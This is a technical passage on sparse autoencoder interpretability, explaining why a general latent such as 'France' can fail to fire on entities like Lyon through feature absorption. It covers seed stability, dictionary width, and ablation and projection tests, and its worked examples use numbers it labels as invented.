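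A zero activation can therefore be stronger evidence against a concept in one SAE than in another. Suppose half the cities in a test set are French. In a sparse SAE, the "France" latent fires on 50% of the French cities and 1% of the others, so a city on which it doesn't fire still has a 34% chance of being French. In a denser SAE, the latent fires on 90% of the French cities and 20% of the others, so that chance is only 11%. But when the latent fires, the chance that the city is French is 82% in the denser SAE, compared with 98% in the sparse one.

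A latent with high recall is therefore better for claiming that a fact is absent, and one with high precision is better for claiming that it is present. If the claim is about the model, recall should cover only the French cities whose country the probe finds at that layer. Otherwise, cities whose country the model doesn't represent there also lower the latent's recall.

### Does a larger dictionary find the right units?

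Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, argue that SAEs don't converge on one correct set of latents as they grow, so using the widest one available may not solve these problems. They call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones).

Leask and colleagues tested completeness by *stitching*, or inserting latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, they call the latent novel, because it adds information the smaller SAE lacked. If the reconstruction gets worse, the latent duplicates something the smaller SAE already had, and it can replace the corresponding latents there. They did this with eight SAEs on GPT-2 small, with widths from 768 to 98,304, and two Gemma Scope SAEs. The larger SAEs contained both kinds of latent, and the novel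 ones show that the smaller SAEs were incomplete.

The evidence on atomicity is harder to reconcile with the view that bigger SAEs are better. Some latents in the larger SAEs each resembled several latents in the smaller one, which suggests that they combine concepts. Leask and colleagues illustrate why an SAE would learn such combinations with an example of three colours and three shapes. Six latents, one for each colour and shape, can describe every coloured shape with two active at a time, while nine latents, one per combination, need only one active. A sparsity penalty therefore favours the nine once the SAE is wide enough. Leask and colleagues also broke single latents of large SAEs, such as one for Einstein, into more general parts.

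If the colours are France, Spain and Italy, and the shapes are ports, capitals and ski resorts, the small dictionary has a latent for France. The large one has latents for French ports, French capitals and French ski resorts but none for France, so widening the dictionary has removed the latent the researcher was looking for.

The stitching results may not sort latents cleanly. Trying every combination was infeasible, so Leask and colleagues classified latents by decoder similarity, with a cutoff of 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma Scope that they chose after exploring the data. The cutoff affects how many latents count as novel, but it seems unlikely to have produced the combined latents. Leask and colleagues recommend treating width as a practical choice and trying several widths.

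Michaud and colleagues suggest another reason why a larger dictionary may still miss rare features. Some features, such as position on a circle, may need more than one dimension. When they trained SAEs on points from a circle, the loss kept falling as more latents divided the circle into shorter arcs, and levelled off only after dozens had been added. If a common feature behaves this way, adding latents to it can reduce the loss more than representing rarer features that have none.

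The outcome depends on two rates. Let feature frequencies fall off as $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and let the loss on a feature fall as $n^{-\beta}$ when $n$ latents share it. If $\alpha < \beta$, the number of features found, $D$, grows in proportion to the width $N$. If $\beta < \alpha$,

$$D(N) \propto N^{\frac{1+\beta}{1+\alpha}}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, an SAE with ten times as many latents learns only about five times as many features. In one simulation where only the most common feature had this gradual loss curve, an SAE with 100 million latents learned 3 million features.

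This is a simulation, and Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs behave like it. Their rough estimates of $\alpha$ run from 0.07 to 0.7, depending on the method. They measured a $\beta$ of about 0.05 on artificial hyperspheres of six to eight dimensions where every point had the same strength. When strength varied, which they consider more realistic, the loss stopped improving after about two latents per dimension. They think this is probably the strongest argument against the pathological case. They also looked for crowding in Gemma Scope and did not find a very large share of latents with nearly identical decoder directions. The figure of 3 million is best read as showing that a dictionary can get wider without a matching gain in coverage. The borough result is better evidence that real coverage is incomplete.

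### Whether another training run finds the same latents

Even at a fixed width, the latents an SAE learns depend partly on the random seed for its starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in this seed. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared across seeds.

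In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured this for individual latents. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 64, and counted how often each latent of one SAE reappeared in the others. Two latents matched if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The table gives some of their results, including those for other SAE types at the same layer and width.

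| SAE type | L0 | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |

These percentages aren't directly comparable with the 30% because the models and widths differ, and because Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder directions to lead to the same pairing. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) lists both a looser count based on decoder directions and a stricter one that includes the encoder, which shows how much the definition can vary. Both studies found ReLU SAEs more stable than TopK ones, though in Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison the ReLU SAEs had worse reconstruction.

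Unstable latents had less effect on the model's output, and their explanations more often described surface patterns, such as words that begin with "Tor". A latent for a country may therefore be more reproducible than one for a fragment of a city's name, though Gerasimov and colleagues didn't test countries. With longer training, the share of unstable latents fell, then levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

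Together, the unstable latents spanned similar subspaces from run to run, so they were not simply noise. This suggests that different SAEs often learn different directions for the same region of activation space. In a synthetic test with 20 known features in a shared plane, the SAEs recovered the plane fairly consistently, but individual latents in it reappeared only about 25% of the time. If the country signal sits in such a region, the latents' summed contribution along the probe direction should vary less between runs than the value of any one latent.

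Good scores on standard benchmarks don't guarantee reproducible latents. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). For one SAE type on Gemma-2-2B, the share of latents that closely matched the reference rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million, though reconstruction was already close to the reference at 25 million. Looser matches could be misleading. One matched a latent for medical topics in the small-data SAE with a latent for mathematical expressions and code in the reference. Ghosh and colleagues recommend checking reproducibility explicitly whenever a claim rests on individual latents.

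### What to report, and why to try several widths

A reader can't judge a silent latent without knowing which dictionary it belongs to and how the researcher chose it. A report on Lyon should give:

- the model, the layer, and the SAE's type, width, share of dead latents and amount of training data;
- the L0 on the prompts in the study, which may differ from the published average;
- the method that picked out the "France" latent, and any others that k-sparse probing added;
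- the precision and recall of that latent or group on held-out cities, with the number of cities;
- every dictionary the researcher tried, including those in which a "France" latent did fire on Lyon;
- whether a matching latent appears in an SAE trained from another seed, if one exists.

The claim "The 'France' latent does not fire on Lyon" then becomes something like "At layer 12, in an SAE with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 80, the three latents that best identify French cities fire on 88 of 100 such cities, but not on Lyon." The second version shows that Lyon is one of twelve exceptions, and that the latents' failure to fire is weak evidence about the model.

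The easiest way to check whether a missing latent is specific to one dictionary is to try SAEs of several widths at the same layer. A narrow SAE may have a single latent for France where a wider one splits the concept across several, and a wider SAE may have a latent for a concept too rare for the narrow one to represent. The SAEs should have similar L0 values, or an effect of sparsity could be mistaken for an effect of width.

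If the country latent in one dictionary fires on Lyon and performs well on other cities, a country latent that doesn't fire in another dictionary is no longer evidence that the country is absent. If none of the country latents fire on Lyon, that supports the claim of absence much less than one firing would count against it, because the dictionaries are all trained to be sparse and can share the faults this causes. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in the wider and sparser ones.

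## Why a general latent falls silent on particular entities

Absorption can lower an SAE's training loss. Suppose the activation at "Lyon" contains one direction for France and another for Lyon, each with length 1. An SAE with a latent for each can reconstruct it by firing both, for a total activation of 2. If the model never represents Lyon without France, the SAE can instead add the France direction to the decoder of the "Lyon" latent and leave the "France" latent off. The reconstruction is just as good, but only one latent fires, so the sparsity penalty is lower. The "France" latent still fires on French places that have no latent of their own, and it still looks like a latent for France.

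### The toy model

Chanin and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data, where they knew the true features. They used four features, represented by perpendicular unit vectors in a 50-dimensional space. Feature 0 occurred in 25% of activations and features 1, 2 and 3 in 5% each, always with strength 1. They trained an SAE with four latents on 100 million of these activations, using an L1 penalty.

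When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four, with one latent for each. The researchers then made feature 1 occur only together with feature 0, while keeping its overall rate at 5%. The latents for features 2 and 3 were unaffected, but the other two changed:

| Latent | Fires when | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| General (feature 0) | feature 0 is present and feature 1 is absent | feature 0 |
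| Specific (feature 1) | feature 1 is present | feature 0 + feature 1 |

At these rates, feature 1 is present in one in five occurrences of feature 0. The general latent therefore misses 20% of its cases, although it never fires when feature 0 is absent and its decoder direction matches feature 0 perfectly. A researcher who compared that direction with a probe, or read examples on which the latent fires, would not notice the missed cases.

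The SAE had as many latents as there were features, and the feature directions did not overlap. Absorption therefore doesn't require a shortage of latents or superposition. It doesn't require an L1 penalty either. Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger toy model with 12 features, using a batch TopK SAE, which limits the average number of active latents instead of penalizing their activations. In that SAE, merging two directions into one latent allows another latent to be active, which improves the reconstruction.

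### The proof in steps

Chanin and colleagues also prove that absorption lowers the loss, and that even a small amount of it helps. Let $g$ be the general direction (France) and $s$ the specific one (Lyon), both of length 1 and at right angles. A number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets how much of $g$ the specific latent absorbs. The two latents read and write as follows, with no bias terms:

| Latent | Encoder | Decoder |
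|---|---|---|
| General | $g - \delta s$ | $g$ |
| Specific | $s$ | $s + \delta g$ |

1. If the activation is $g$ alone, as for a French village without its own latent, the general latent fires at 1 and the specific latent at 0. The reconstruction is $g$.
2. If the activation is $g + s$, the general latent fires at $1 - \delta$ and the specific latent at 1. The reconstruction is $(1-\delta)g + s + \delta g = g + s$.
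3. If neither feature is present, neither latent fires.
4. The activation $s$ alone never occurs, because Lyon implies France.

The reconstruction is therefore perfect for every value of $\delta$, and only the sparsity penalty can distinguish between them. Let $q$ be the share of activations that contain both features and $r$ the share that contain only the general one. The average total activation of the two latents is

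$$q(2 - \delta) + r$$

This falls steadily as $\delta$ rises, so the loss is lowest at $\delta = 1$, where the general latent never fires when the specific one does. With the toy model's rates, $q = 0.05$ and $r = 0.20$, the average falls from 0.30 to 0.25.

The proof lets the specific latent's decoder direction grow longer as it absorbs more of $g$, whereas SAEs trained with an L1 penalty normally fix that length. At length 1, the specific latent has to fire at $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ to write the same vector, so the total for an activation with both features falls from 2 to about 1.41 instead of to 1. Absorption still lowers the loss at every step, but the total reduction is only a little over half as large.

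The argument compares SAEs within one family of solutions, so it shows why training would favour absorption but not that training must produce it. It also suggests that a general latent is most likely to fail on frequently mentioned entities. The saving is proportional to $q$, the frequency of the specific feature, and the specific feature needs its own latent before it can absorb anything. Templeton and colleagues found that frequently mentioned names are more likely to have one. The "France" latent should therefore be more likely to fail to fire on Lyon or Marseille than on a village, and a researcher who tests it only on little-known towns could overestimate its recall on famous cities.

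### When the general latent fires weakly

Real features vary in strength. When Chanin and colleagues added some variation to the strength of feature 0, the general latent no longer went silent every time:

| Strength of general feature | Strength of specific feature | General latent | Specific latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
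| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

They call this *partial absorption*. The numbers fit the proof if $\delta$ is about 0.78 and the decoder directions have length 1. Whenever the specific latent fires, it adds about 0.78 of the general direction, and the general latent adds the rest, which is 0.22 in the second row, 0.12 in the third and nothing in the last. A latent can't fire negatively to correct an excess, which is one reason an SAE would stop short of full absorption when strengths vary.

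If this happened with Lyon, the "France" latent might fire at a fifth of its usual strength. A researcher could mistake that for a weak representation of the country, although the model represents France as strongly at Lyon as elsewhere. In a JumpReLU SAE, the small activation might also fall below the latent's threshold and become zero.

Absorption can occur even when the specific feature doesn't always imply the general one. In another run, feature 1 occurred with feature 0 only 95% of the time. The general latent fired at 0.67 when both were present and at 1.00 when feature 0 was alone. When feature 1 occurred without feature 0, the specific latent still fired, at 0.95. By the same arithmetic as before, it then added about 0.3 of a general feature that wasn't there. "Lyon" is also a surname, so a "Lyon" latent that has partly absorbed France could add some France to the reconstruction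 of a person's name. That would be an error in the opposite direction, since the model had not represented the country.

### The word "short"

Chanin and colleagues examined the earlier case of "short" in Gemma-2-2B's layer 3 Gemma Scope SAE, which has a width of 16,000 and an L0 of 59. Latent 6510 detects words that start with S fairly well, with an F1 of 0.81. It does not fire on "short", although the model can spell the word and a linear probe on the same activations classifies it correctly. Latent 1085, the one for "short", fires instead.

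Latent 1085 fires strongly enough to make up for its weaker alignment with the probe. This shows that the reconstruction contains the information, but not that the model uses it from there.

To test that, the researchers gave the model examples of words with their first letters and asked for the first letter of "short". They measured the logit (the model's raw score) for S minus the average logit for the other 25 letters. They then inserted the SAE into the model and added back the error term, which leaves the output unchanged. From there, they set one latent at a time to zero. Setting latent 1085 to zero changed the measure by more than 6. For every other latent, the change was well below 0.5.

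This result had two possible explanations. The model might get the first letter from the component of latent 1085 along the probe direction, or it might use the rest of the latent to identify the word "short" and retrieve its spelling later. To test this, the researchers projected the probe direction out of latent 1085 and repeated the ablation, removing only the rest of the latent. The ablation no longer had an effect. The latent's cosine similarity to the probe is 0.12, so the component along the probe direction makes up only about 1.4% of the latent's squared length, but it accounts for nearly all of the latent's effect on the answer.

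The same pair of ablations would work for a "Lyon" latent, with a probe for France replacing the probe for S. If removing the whole latent lowered the model's score for "France" but removing everything except its France component did not, the latent would be carrying the information about the country. A large effect from the first ablation would be much harder to interpret on its own, because removing the information about the city may also stop the model from naming the country.

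### From letters to cities

Facts about places often form longer chains than "short" and S. Lyon implies France, and France implies Europe (setting aside the overseas territories). Extending the argument to three levels gives the following pattern, assuming full absorption and a dictionary with one latent for each level:

| Features in the activation | Latents that fire without absorption | Latents that fire with full absorption |
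|---|---|---|
| Europe, France, Lyon | "Europe", "France", "Lyon" | "Lyon" |
| Europe, France (a village without its own latent) | "Europe", "France" | "France" |
| Europe (text about the continent as a whole) | "Europe" | "Europe" |

With decoder directions of length 1, the total activation in the first row falls from 3 to about 1.73. The "Europe" latent would not fire on Lyon or the village, so the most general attribute would have the most exceptions. A single "Lyon" latent could explain why both "France" and "Europe" are at zero for Lyon, so the two zeros are not independent evidence that the model lacks the fact.

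Absorption depends on which features occur together in the activations, not on which facts are true of the world. Lyon is always in France, but an early layer's activations may represent the city without yet representing its country. The SAE for that layer then has no France direction to absorb. After the MLP layers have added the country, nearly every activation for Lyon contains both features, and the SAE can use fewer active latents by merging them.

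Absorption could therefore begin at the layers where an attribute becomes reliably attached to the entity, so that the general latent stops firing just as the model recalls the fact. This is an inference from the toy model; Chanin and colleagues did not measure it. Going by the toy results, the "France" latent might stay at zero in layers where the country was absent, fire fully where Lyon and France occurred together only loosely, drop to perhaps two thirds where France accompanied Lyon 95% of the time, and return to zero where it always did. A researcher reading only that latent would conclude that the model recalls the country briefly and then discards it. A probe, however, should show the country signal still rising as the latent falls.

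The available data on layers do not test this. Chanin and colleagues saw no obvious pattern by layer in how often SAEs absorb first-letter features, but a word's first letter is already readable at layer 0, so the model does not recall it at a later layer.

### What an "Einstein" latent contains

If entity latents absorb general attributes, their decoder directions should contain those attributes. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* describes a *meta-SAE* that can be used to check this. It is a second SAE trained on the decoder directions of the first, and it rewrites each direction as a sum of a few *meta-latents*, with a target of about four.

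A latent for Einstein broke down into meta-latents for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. Chanin and colleagues cite an earlier version of this work in which the parts included "German", "Physicist" and "starts with E". An entity latent can evidently combine facts about a person with the spelling of the name. A "Lyon" latent might similarly break down into parts such as "France", "city" and "starts with L".

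Absorption predicts this decoder pattern, but it also involves the encoder. The decomposition doesn't show whether a general Germany latent stays silent on Einstein, because that latent and the Einstein latent could both fire and each contribute part of the Germany direction. A researcher can use the decomposition to find candidates for absorption, but then has to run the SAE on the entity to see which latents are active.

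Sparsity can also favour merged latents when no feature implies another, as in the earlier example of coloured shapes. Once an SAE has a latent for "blue square", it can represent a blue square without activating the latents for "blue" and "square". When one feature strictly implies another, as Lyon implies France, the SAE can activate fewer latents every time the specific feature occurs.

### Does the specific feature have to lie inside the general one?

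Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, dispute that absorption comes from a hierarchy. They use formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics that orders sets by containment. They treat each latent as the set of tokens on which it fires, and place one latent below another if at least 70% of the first latent's tokens are also in the second's set. If neither lies below the other, the two are *incomparable*.

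Zhang and colleagues ran 36 SAEs from SAEBench, all trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, on 168,964 tokens made up of English letters. In the 31 SAEs that showed absorption, they found 7,067 latents that carried a letter's direction on at least three test tokens where the general latent did not fire. None of these absorbing latents lay below the general latent, and 99.99% were incomparable with it. They conclude that absorption is an overlap between two concepts, where the SAE uses the more specific one.

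The figure of none in 7,067 is weaker evidence than it seems. An absorbing latent fires where the general latent does not, so its tokens will tend to lie outside the general latent's set however the underlying features are related. In the toy model, the specific latent fires only when the general latent does not. The two share no tokens, so this method would classify them as incomparable, even though the researchers built feature 1 to occur only when feature 0 does. To determine how the features are related, one has to compare the absorbing latent's tokens with the true cases of the general concept.

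Zhang and colleagues also made that comparison, and it supports them better. About half the tokens that the absorbing latents fired on did not start with the relevant letter. For example, in a TopK SAE with 4,000 latents and an L0 of 40, the general latent for S missed 682 test tokens. Other latents absorbed 486 of these, and latent 2108 alone absorbed 306. It fires on the letter sequence "st", both in words such as "stasis" and inside tokens such as "isStatic" and "RestController". Only 56% of the tokens it fires on start with S, so it does not represent a special case of starting with S.

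The two accounts can both be right, about different latents. Everything the "short" latent is known to fire on starts with S. But many of the absorbing latents at layer 12 fire on a word or stem and its translations, such as "love", "Liebe", "aime" and "amor". A latent for a meaning will often fire on words with different first letters. It is less likely to fire on places in different countries, since the names for Lyon in different languages all refer to a city in France. The hierarchical account may therefore fit entities better than it fits spelling, though overlap can occur with entities too. A latent for Alpine ski resorts could carry the signal for France on Chamonix and also fire on Zermatt, in Switzerland. A search for absorbing latents that considered only those specific to French places would miss it.

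The latents for some semantic groups also don't nest as expected. Zhang and colleagues compared word lists, such as weekdays and months, with broader groups, such as words about time. In 60% of the pairs, the latent that best covered the list and the one for the broader group were not nested, compared with 13% for random subsets of the same size. These comparisons again use the sets on which latents fire, so absorption itself may have caused some of the mismatches.

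In both accounts, sparsity is the main cause. In TopK SAEs with 65,000 latents, the probability that the general latent fired when a more specific one did was 0.41 at an L0 of 40 and 0.91 at an L0 of 160. It reached 0.99 at an L0 of 640, but at that level the general latent fired on at least half the tokens of about nine different letters.

### What the encoder shows

In the proof with full absorption, the specific direction exactly cancels the general latent's response. Zhang and colleagues found that the cancellation was less complete in real TopK SAEs. They looked at tokens on which only a more specific latent fired, and measured the general latent's score before the SAE selected the $K$ largest. With $K = 20$, this score was positive on 85–96% of the tokens, compared with 2–12% for a random latent. The general latent was still responding, but other latents outranked it. In most of the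 SAEs, those with $K = 80$ and above, its median rank was between 500 and 2,900, well outside the top $K$.

In ReLU SAEs, a latent is silent when its score is zero or less, but the silent general latent's score still ranked among the top 0.3–3% of all latents. This suggests that a quick check for Lyon is to compute $w_i \cdot x + b_i$ for the "France" latent and compare it with the same latent's score on cities outside France. An unusually high score without firing is a sign that the country may be present and that another latent has absorbed its direction.

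Zhang and colleagues also report that the encoder directions of general and specific latents are nearly at right angles. This is compatible with absorption when many latents share in it. The proof gives a cosine similarity of about −0.71 under full absorption, but only for one absorbing latent. If a general latent has to avoid firing on $n$ separate specific features, all at right angles to one another, its similarity with each is $-1/\sqrt{1+n}$. In the TopK SAE with 65,000 latents and an L0 of 40, a letter had about 79 absorbing latents, which gives a similarity of about −0.11.

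A general latent can also fail to fire because the model represents the attribute only weakly. The general latents for the letters B and M missed many Indonesian verbs with the prefixes *ber-* and *meN-*. Even among the missed verbs that a probe could classify, other latents had absorbed only 1 of 84 *ber-* verbs and 6 of 243 *meN-* verbs. If the "France" latent misses an obscure village and no other latent encodes the village's country, absorption doesn't explain the miss.

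### Another meaning of "absorption"

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, give an exact condition for absorption, but mean something else by the word. In their model, several specific features from one family are active at once, as when a single activation contains apple, banana and pear. Each consists of a shared parent direction $v$ plus a part of its own, of length $\alpha$. With $k$ of them active, the SAE can encode the activation in two simple ways:

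| Encoding | Reconstruction error | Sparsity cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent for each child | 0 | $\lambda k$ | $\lambda k$ |
| One latent for the parent | $\alpha^2 k$ | $\lambda$ | $\alpha^2 k + \lambda$ |

Here $\lambda$ is the cost of each active latent, however strongly it fires. The parent latent alone becomes cheaper when $\lambda$ exceeds

$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

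With three active children and $\alpha = 0.5$, this boundary is 0.375. Above it, the children collapse into the parent direction and the SAE no longer distinguishes them.

For Lyon, this would have the opposite effect from the absorption of "short". The "France" latent would fire and the "Lyon" latent would be missing, so a researcher could see the country but might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent the city. The formula also has no boundary at $k = 1$, where using one child latent adds $\lambda$ to the loss and using the parent latent adds $\lambda + \alpha^2$. Normally only one city is active at the token "Lyon", so the result has little bearing on the usual trace. It might matter at a later token that gathers information about several French cities.

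*HiPACE* distinguishes this structural collapse from the skipped cases that Chanin and colleagues measured, and its theorem covers only the collapse. The paper attributes the skipped cases to the dynamics of L1 training, but that explanation doesn't fit well with the batch TopK toy model, which showed the same pattern without an L1 penalty.

The formula predicted the transition in artificial data to within 15% in all 30 settings tested. Those tests compared the losses of the two encodings under the theory's own assumptions, so they mainly confirm the algebra. In TopK SAEs trained on such data, the transition came within one step of the predicted sparsity level in 12 of 16 settings.

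To test the theory on a real model, the researchers used TopK SAEs for Pythia-160m and families of nouns from WordNet, a database of word meanings. For each family, they measured how much better, on average, the SAE's decoder directions matched the parent direction than the child directions. The theory predicts a smaller gap for families with a higher boundary. After controlling for family size, the correlation between boundary and gap was −0.68 at layer 6 and −0.93 at layer 11. The researchers then kept the method fixed and tested new families, which gave correlations of −0.61 and −0.91. Groups of unrelated nouns did not produce correlations this strong.

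These are good signs of family structure in the dictionary, but the researchers developed this measure after their preregistered test failed. That test was based on which latent fired most strongly on each word and required a correlation of −0.6 or lower. The result was +0.41, which they traced to an effect of family size. The later tests cover one small model and do not control for word frequency. Adding the parent direction to the activations at layer 6 raised the model's scores for the parent category, but adding a child direction raised them by the same amount. The intervention therefore supports a role for the family's shared subspace but does not show that the model relies on the parent direction in particular.

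## Testing for absorption, and what other dictionaries change

Suppose the "France" latent does not fire on Lyon, k-sparse probing has found no second "France" latent that does, and a probe can still recover the country from the activation. Either a more specific latent carries this information or the SAE has failed to reconstruct it. Testing for absorption means looking for the specific latent and checking whether the model's answer depends on it.

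### The ablation test

Chanin and colleagues designed such a test for the first letters of words. Applied to French cities, it has four steps:

1. Find the main latents for "in France" with k-sparse probing, including every latent that raises F1 by more than 0.03.
2. Collect the held-out French cities that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of the main latents fires.
3. For each of these cities, estimate how much zeroing each active latent would lower the model's score for "France" relative to other countries.
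4. Count the city as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe direction, and its effect is at least 1.0 larger than the next latent's.

The absorption rate is then

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{absorbed cities}}{\text{French cities the probe classifies correctly}}$$

For step 3, Chanin and colleagues used integrated gradients, a faster approximation to ablation that accumulates gradients along a path from a baseline to the actual input. If more than 200 words with a given letter reached this step, they tested a random 200.

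In an earlier invented example, three latents fired on 88 of 100 French cities. Suppose the probe recognises those 88 and 10 of the other 12, and 7 of the 10 pass step 4. The absorption rate is then 7 out of 98, or about 7%. With so few cities, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 3.5% to 14%. Absorption doesn't explain the two cities that the probe missed, and the three that didn't pass step 4 need a closer look.

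Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting their data, and say that a wide range of values would work: 0.01 to 0.05 for the rise in F1, 0 to 0.05 for the cosine, and 0.5 to 3.0 for the gap between effects. Those ranges apply to spelling, and the gap threshold needs checking again for countries, because a score that compares "France" with 200 other countries may behave differently from one that compares the letter S with 25 others.

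The choice of wrong answers to compare against also matters. Chanin and colleagues subtracted the average score of the wrong letters, and got almost the same curves when they subtracted only the highest of those scores. But with countries, removing the "Lyon" latent might raise the score for Belgium and leave the other wrong answers unchanged. The average over 200 countries would hardly change, while the gap between France and Belgium would shrink.

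The test probably underestimates absorption. It misses cases where a main latent still fires weakly and cases where several latents share the signal, so none stands out.

The ablation test also stops working in later layers. In Gemma-2-2B, attention moves information about the first letter from the word's token to the answer position at around layer 18. After that, zeroing a latent at the word's token has little effect, whatever the latent contains. Chanin and colleagues therefore limited their analysis to layers 0 to 17, though they believe absorption continues in later layers. The cutoff may be different for countries. A researcher can find it by replacing the whole activation at "Lyon" with that of a city in another country, one layer at a time. If this doesn't change the answer at a given layer, ablating a single latent there can't reveal anything.

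### Absorption or chance alignment

The cosine threshold of 0.025 is a weak filter. The residual stream of Gemma-2-2B has about 2,300 dimensions, so the cosine similarity between random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.021. Roughly one random direction in nine would exceed the threshold, or almost 1,900 in a dictionary of 16,000. Chanin and colleagues use the threshold only to avoid running compute-intensive ablations on latents that clearly don't align with the probe.

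Most of the absorbing latents they detected had a cosine similarity of about 0.05 to 0.15. By the same calculation, around 130 random directions in the dictionary would exceed 0.05, but almost certainly none would reach the 0.12 of the "short" latent. Decoder directions aren't random, so these estimates are rough.

A large ablation effect doesn't prove absorption either. As a control, the researcher should repeat the ablation after removing the probe direction from the latent, as Chanin and colleagues did for "short".

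An easier control uses probes for other countries. If the "Lyon" latent has absorbed France, it should align with the France probe much more than with probes for Japan or Brazil. The researcher can repeat this for every city latent she can find. If the alignment were due to chance, cities would match the wrong country about as often as the right one. Results may be less clear for neighbouring countries, since France and Belgium, for example, probably share some directions.

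### The projection version in SAEBench

Karvonen and colleagues replaced the ablation with a calculation based on the probe direction, so their version works at any layer. It also counts partial absorption and cases where several latents share the signal. For each input that the probe classifies correctly, let $M$ be the total contribution of the main latents along the probe direction, and $A$ the sum of the *positive* contributions of the other latents. If $M$ is smaller than the full projection $p \cdot x$, the input scores

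$$\frac{A}{A + M}$$

and otherwise it scores zero. The overall score is the average over all these inputs. SAEBench reports one minus this average, so a higher published number means less absorption.

The method has settings for a minimum contribution, a minimum cosine similarity, and a maximum number of absorbing latents, but their default values exclude nothing. Every latent with a positive contribution therefore counts as absorbing, and negative contributions don't offset the positive ones. Suppose 80 unrelated latents fire at a strength of 2 and point in random directions. Their positive contributions add up to about 1.3, and their negative contributions cancel that almost exactly. If the main latents contribute 5, the input can still score 0.21 even though no latent has absorbed anything. A score for French cities therefore needs a baseline, such as the score with a random direction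 in place of the probe.

The denominator also leaves out the error term. In the first table of invented numbers, the row where the SAE misses the signal has 0 for the "France" latent, 0.3 for unrelated latents and 5.3 for the error. If the contributions that make up the 0.3 are all positive, this row scores 0.3/0.3, or 1, which would mean complete absorption even though the SAE failed to reconstruct the signal.

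Chanin and colleagues describe a variant that avoids this by dividing a latent's contribution by the full projection:

$$\frac{f_i\,(p \cdot d_i)}{p \cdot x}$$

For the same row, this gives 0.3/6.0, or 5%. This measure is the better one for a claim about one city because it shows how much of the model's signal the latent accounts for.

### A worked example with two cities

The example below uses invented numbers to apply the projection identity to Limoges and Lyon at one layer, with the average over cities outside France for comparison. The cosine similarity with the probe is 0.60 for the decoder direction of the "France" latent and 0.15 for that of the "Lyon" latent.

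| Contribution along $p$ | Limoges | Lyon | Average city outside France |
|---|---|---|---|
| "France" latent | 8.0 × 0.60 = 4.8 | 0 | 0 |
| "Lyon" latent | 0 | 20 × 0.15 = 3.0 | 0 |
| Other latents, positive | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Other latents, negative | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Bias | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Error | 0.5 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Total $p \cdot x$ | 6.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 |

The model represents France equally strongly at Limoges and Lyon, 5.0 above the average elsewhere. For Limoges, the "France" latent supplies 4.8 of that difference and the error term supplies 0.2. For Lyon, the "Lyon" latent supplies 3.0 and the error term supplies 2.0.

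The SAEBench score for Limoges is 0.7/(0.7 + 4.8), or 0.13, although nothing has absorbed its country. Lyon scores 3.7/3.7, or 1, but this does not account for the 40% of the difference that the SAE failed to reconstruct.

The ablation test could also miss real absorption. Zeroing the "Lyon" latent lowers the total from 6.0 to 3.0, still well above the 1.0 for cities outside France. The procedure adds the error term back, so the model can still use the signal in it. If the model's score for "France" hardly changes, the test won't count Lyon as absorbed.

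A correct description of this case would be: "At this layer, the country is readable at 'Lyon'. The 'Lyon' latent carries 60% of the signal, the error term carries 40%, and the 'France' latent carries none."

### How common absorption is

Chanin and colleagues measured absorption in the Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and in SAEs they trained on the early layers of Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. They found it in both ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty and TopK SAEs. Absorption rates increased with width and sparsity, showed no obvious pattern by layer, and varied widely between letters. The average rate over letters may therefore differ greatly from the rate for a given letter, and the same could be true of countries.

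Karvonen and colleagues saw the same trends with the projection version. They trained seven types of SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 4,000 to 65,000 latents. Absorption increased with width in all seven types, though only slightly in the Matryoshka SAE. It fell as L0 rose. Chance contributions probably don't explain that fall, because they should, if anything, raise the score in denser SAEs, where more latents fire.

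The effect of width is harder to interpret because every SAE was trained on the same 500 million tokens, so the widest ones had the least training per latent. Results also differed substantially for the much smaller Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the smaller model's weaker representation of concepts such as spelling. If so, an absorption rate is only informative when the model represents the attribute well, which is another reason to start from cities whose country the model correctly identifies.

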